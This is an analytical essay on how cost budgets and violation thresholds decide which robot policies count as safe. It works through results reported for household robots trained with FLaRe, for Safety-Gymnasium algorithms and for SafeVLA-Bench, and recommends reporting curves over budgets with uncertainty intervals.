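| 50% | 5.80 | Safety-trained, FLaRe-RS |

Zero, one or two policies can count as safe, depending on a percentage that isn't based on harm. The safety-trained policy still ranks first under any budget that at least one of the nine policies meets, because it has the lowest cost and the highest success rate on all three tasks.

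Under an absolute budget of 5 for every task, the safety-trained policy passes on finding and picking up objects but fails on fetching, where no policy passes. A relative budget of 20% of FLaRe's cost is more lenient on fetching because FLaRe's cost there was so high. If the budget is based on FLaRe's test costs instead of its converged costs, it is 1.42 for picking up and 8.67 for fetching. The safety-trained policy then passes on fetching with a cost of 8.084, but the paper also reports a cost of 8.984 for the same policy and task, which would fail.

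### What a relative budget certifies

A policy that meets the 20% budget has a cost at least 80% below FLaRe's. This is useful evidence about a training method, and a ratio is arguably less misleading than an absolute limit when one unit of cost can be anything from a bump in a corner to a falling knife. But the ratio is weak evidence of whether a robot is safe enough for someone's home, because the budget allows more violations when the baseline is less safe. If the 20% rule were applied to the Humanoid's speed limit, it would allow speeding on 192 of 1,000 steps.

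Which policies pass also depends on the baseline used to set the budget. If the object-search budget were 20% of Poliformer's test cost, it would be 1.84, and the safety-trained policy would exceed it by 0.01. At 20% of the test cost of the least safe SPOC policy, the budget would be 4.71, and FLaRe-RS would exceed it by less than 0.05. All three baselines are published policies trained without a cost, and household safety gives no reason to choose FLaRe over the other two.

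Whether a policy keeps within its budget can also depend on the test conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested the safety-trained policy on object search with altered colours, lighting and materials, and with all three altered at once. Its cost ranged from 2.490 to 3.212, so it exceeded the 2.32 budget every time. It also exceeded the budget in five of six tests with altered instructions or camera images. In the sixth, labelled "Order Change", its cost was 1.285 but its success rate fell to 19.5%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that in all ten tests the policy was still much safer than FLaRe was under normal conditions. Judged only on whether it kept within the budget, the policy would fail nine tests and pass the one in which its success rate was lowest.

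#### A total that hides one hazard

In training, Zhang and colleagues add up the five kinds of violation and apply a single penalty to the sum, instead of giving each kind its own budget. They also break down the costs from one object-search test by hazard. The third column shows the result of applying the 20% rule to each hazard separately, which Zhang and colleagues do not do.

| Hazard | FLaRe's cost | 20% of it | Safety-trained policy's cost | Within budget? |
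|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 7.790 | 1.558 | 0.535 | Yes |
| Blind spots | 3.730 | 0.746 | 1.090 | No |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.065 | No |
| Fragile collections | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Critical points | 0.220 | 0.044 | 0.055 | No |
| Total | 12.010 | 2.402 | 1.770 | Yes |

The safety-trained policy meets the total cost budget but exceeds three of the five separate budgets. Most of its improvement comes from corners, which make up 65% of FLaRe's cost. Zhang and colleagues write that costs fell substantially in every category. That is true compared with the original SPOC policy, whose cost for dangerous equipment was 0.218, but the safety-trained policy touched dangerous equipment about three times as often as FLaRe did.

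This last difference may be due to chance. If the averages come from 200 episodes, FLaRe had 4 violating steps and the safety-trained policy had 13, and one robot stuck against one stove could account for the gap. The result also shows a weakness of relative budgets for rare hazards. A budget of 0.004 allows less than one violating step in 200 episodes only because FLaRe happened to have so few. An evaluator who thinks a robot should never touch a live stovetop can set that budget at zero without a baseline.

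### Training to a budget

Zhang and colleagues trained policies for object search with budgets of 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's converged cost. Stricter budgets produced policies with lower costs, but they report that a budget as strict as 10% might slightly reduce success. They chose 20% to balance low cost with success.

In these training runs, the budget changes the policy itself, whereas the table above applies three budgets to fixed policies. No policy in the table meets a budget of 1.16, but that doesn't show the budget is out of reach, because the safety-trained policy was trained with a limit of 2.32. During its training, the cost usually fell below that limit within about a million of the 15 million steps and then stayed there. After that, the algorithm put little pressure on the policy to become safer.

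Choosing the 20% limit to balance success and cost makes it circular as a definition of safety, because a harder task would justify a looser limit even if its violations did the same harm. The balance is still a sensible target for a training run.

The choice of training algorithm can matter as much as the budget. Two variants of the Lagrangian method had object-search costs of 1.64 and 3.33, so only the first meets the 2.32 budget. The first variant's success rate was 85.9%, slightly below the main policy's 86.5%. With these variants included, the budget does affect which policy ranks highest. At budgets between 1.64 and 1.854, only the first variant passes. From 1.854 upwards, the main policy also passes and ranks highest because of its higher success rate.

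### How a budget picks the winner

The effect is larger in Safety-Gymnasium. On PointGoal1, where a small robot drives to a series of goals past hazards, Ji and colleagues report the following rewards and costs for nine algorithms.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 11.99 | 18.15 |
| PCPO | 18.79 | 20.48 |
| TRPO-Lag | 18.99 | 22.87 |
| RCPO | 13.90 | 24.66 |
| CPPO-PID | 8.15 | 26.31 |
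| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 |
| FOCOPS | 14.77 | 32.95 |
| PPO-Lag | 12.46 | 37.62 |
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 |

At the official budget of 25, four algorithms pass and TRPO-Lag has the highest reward among them. A budget of 19 would make CUP the winner, 21 would favour PCPO, 28 CPO, and 50 PPO, which doesn't try to be safe at all. The costs are the same in every case. In general, the best result available within a budget d is

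R*(d) = max { R(π) : J(π) ≤ d }

where R(π) is the reward or success rate of policy π and J(π) its average cost. R* can only rise or stay level as the budget grows. It rises each time the budget reaches the cost of a policy that outperforms every cheaper one.

Four of the nine algorithms are never the best choice, whatever the budget. RCPO, for example, has both a lower reward and a higher cost than TRPO-Lag. This conclusion is more robust than the choice of a winner at a budget of 25, because it doesn't depend on which budget is chosen. By the same reasoning, FLaRe is worse than the safety-trained policy on all three household tasks.

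Random variation also makes the classifications at a budget of 25 fragile. CPO exceeds the budget by 2.44, and RCPO is under it by 0.34. Ji and colleagues base these averages on ten evaluation rounds over several training seeds, and navigation results varied considerably between runs. Another set of rollouts could easily put RCPO over the budget and CPO, which has the highest reward of the constrained algorithms, under it.

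### Success and safety on SafeVLA-Bench

SafeVLA-Bench has no cost budget. Fan and colleagues report each policy's safety rate, the share of its rollouts that break no applicable rule, and leave the reader to decide what rate is acceptable. Their main comparison shows that a ranking by task success is a poor substitute for one by safety. These are seven of the 18 policies on LIBERO, with 800 rollouts each:

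| Policy | Success rate | Rank by success | Safety rate | Rank by safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 97.9% | 1 | 80.9% | 5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 3 (tied) | 82.0% | 1 |
| π₀.₅ | 96.6% | 9 | 77.6% | 11 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 96.4% | 10 | 81.5% | 2 (tied) |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 13 | 72.0% | 17 |
| π₀-FAST | 86.6% | 16 | 71.8% | 18 |
| OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 18 | 77.4% | 13 |

GR00T-N1.7 has a success rate almost 25 points higher than OpenVLA-7B's but is less safe. On RoboCasa-365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks first of nine policies by success and sixth by safety.

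Success and safety appear fairly closely related when all suites are pooled (Kendall's τ = 0.53), mostly because of differences between suites. RoboCasa-365 is hard, so policies there fail more and break more rules. Within a suite, τ averages 0.34, meaning that the policy that succeeds more often is also the safer one in about two out of three pairs. The relationship was statistically significant in only two of the five suites.

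The top policies have similar safety rates. If the 800 rollouts are independent, the 95% interval for VLA-Adapter's safety rate runs from about 79% to 84.5%, which includes the measured rates of the next seven policies.

### Moving the violation thresholds

Fan and colleagues rescored the same rollouts with different cost budgets, leaving the success labels unchanged. The table shows how the average safety rate changed and how closely the ranking by safety rate matched the original ranking. The last column counts the suites in which the safest policy stayed the same.

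| Changed limit | Mean safety, LIBERO | Mean safety, RoboCasa-365 | Kendall's τ_b with original ranking | Same safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (200 N, 5 mm, 15°, 87 N·m) | 78.1% | 49.1% | – | – |
| Force, 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% | 0.55 | 3 of 5 |
| Force, 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% | 0.68 | 0 of 5 |
| Displacement, 10 mm | 80.3% | 49.2% | 0.83 | 5 of 5 |
| Tilt, 20° | 78.7% | 50.1% | 0.96 | 5 of 5 |
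| Tilt, 30° | 79.1% | 53.0% | 0.87 | 4 of 5 |
| Torque, 176 N·m | 78.1% | 49.1% | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |

The force limit has by far the largest effect. On RoboCasa-365, the average policy is safe in about a quarter of rollouts at 100 N and in more than three-quarters at 500 N. Raising the limit also reduces the share of successes that break a rule from 71.1% to 25.5%, which is still high enough to support the finding that task success hides violations.

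Whether a policy meets a budget also depends on the force limit used to define an unsafe rollout. Suppose a buyer accepts policies that are unsafe in at most 25% of rollouts. The average unsafe rate on LIBERO is 39.1% at a limit of 100 N, 21.9% at 200 N and 13.0% at 500 N, so a policy with the average rate fails at 100 N but passes at 200 N and 500 N.

#### How stable are the rankings?

Fan and colleagues conclude that rankings are robust to moderate changes in the limits. For the safety rate, agreement averages 0.81 over the six changes, so about one pair of policies in ten changes order, ignoring ties.

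As with the torque limit, results that could not change inflate this average. No policy's safety rate changed in 11 of the 30 combinations of change and suite, partly because the tilt rule applies in only two of the five suites. In the other 19, agreement averages 0.71, and the safest policy stays the same in 11 of those 19.

Seven of the eight changes in which policy ranked safest came from moving the force limit, and the eighth came from raising the tilt limit to 30°. The ranking is therefore quite robust to changes in the displacement and tilt limits, but changing the force limit makes between 16% and 23% of pairs swap places. This is awkward because the 200 N force limit, borrowed from a specification about contact with people, is also one of the hardest to defend.

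No suite keeps its safest policy at 500 N, but this is a smaller change than it seems. Fan and colleagues count it as a change even if a sole leader becomes tied for first place. Some of the original leads were also tiny. On LIBERO-Spatial, VLA-Adapter led InternVLA-M1 by one rollout in 200.

Some of the reordering is real, though, and the violation rates for individual rules show why. On LIBERO-Goal, X-VLA is the safest policy, with a safety rate of 75.0%, compared with 71.0% for SimVLA.

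| Rule broken on LIBERO-Goal | X-VLA | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force above 200 N | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| Bystander object moved more than 5 mm | 11.0% | 5.5% |
| Arm touching itself | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If the force limit were so high that no rollout broke it, X-VLA would still be unsafe in at least 11.0% of rollouts and SimVLA in at most 6.0%, so SimVLA must become the safer policy at some limit above 200 N. A lenient force limit favours policies that hit things hard but leave other objects in place, while a strict one favours policies that hit things gently but move other objects. Changing the budget on the safety rate could not reverse the policies' ranking in this way.

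Fan and colleagues also tried much looser limits, such as allowing a bystander object to move 50 mm. When they relaxed every limit, agreement fell to 0.44 and the mean safety rate on LIBERO rose to 94.9%. They reasonably treat this as a change in what the benchmark measures, because a rule that allows a 50 mm push no longer separates touching an object from pushing it.

### Publishing a curve instead of a verdict

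An evaluator can report which policies count as safe under a range of budgets, instead of relying on one, and include each policy's task success. The table does this for LIBERO-10, the suite with the longest tasks, using the rates published by Fan and colleagues. The budget is the maximum share of a policy's rollouts that may be unsafe.

| Budget | Policies that pass | Highest success rate among them | Safe successes of that policy |
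|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 18 | – | – |
| 21% | 1 | OpenVLA-7B, 41.0% | 32.0% |
| 26% | 3 | VLA-Adapter, 94.0% | 70.0% |
| 29% | 7 | X-VLA, 96.0% | 68.0% |
| 35% | 13 | X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT (tied), 96.0% | 68.0% and 67.0% |

A report that gave only the verdict at a 21% budget would recommend OpenVLA-7B, which fails most of its tasks. A slightly looser budget admits a policy that succeeds more than twice as often. Raising the budget beyond 26% adds only two points of success. Someone who considers every violation serious may still prefer OpenVLA-7B, but the table shows how much success they would give up.

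The curve should also show the uncertainty in each result. With 200 rollouts, OpenVLA-7B's unsafe rate of 20.5% has a 95% interval of about 15% to 27%, and VLA-Adapter's rate of 25.5% has one of about 20% to 32%. A policy clearly passes if its whole interval is within the budget, clearly fails if the whole interval is above it, and is otherwise undecided. The table's most striking row, at a budget of 21%, is among its least certain because both policies are undecided there. VLA-Adapter clearly passes only once the budget reaches about 32%.

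For an episode cost, the horizontal axis would be the average cost. A second curve could show the worst 5% of rollouts, since a policy can meet a budget on the average and still have rare rollouts with severe violations. It would help to mark any budget with a physical basis, such as the number of seconds a cup can safely spend near a hot pan.

A budget cannot correct for a badly chosen violation threshold, so the evaluator should draw a separate curve for each plausible threshold, such as 100, 200 and 500 N. Fan and colleagues plan to release the rescored results for every policy and suite, which would let readers draw these curves themselves. If X-VLA and SimVLA rank differently on two of the curves, a buyer has to decide how hard a robot may hit a cupboard before deciding how often it may do so.

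Someone who needs a single decision must still choose a budget. They should choose it before seeing the curve, because once they have seen the LIBERO-10 table, they can pick 21%, 26% or 29% depending on which policy they want to recommend.
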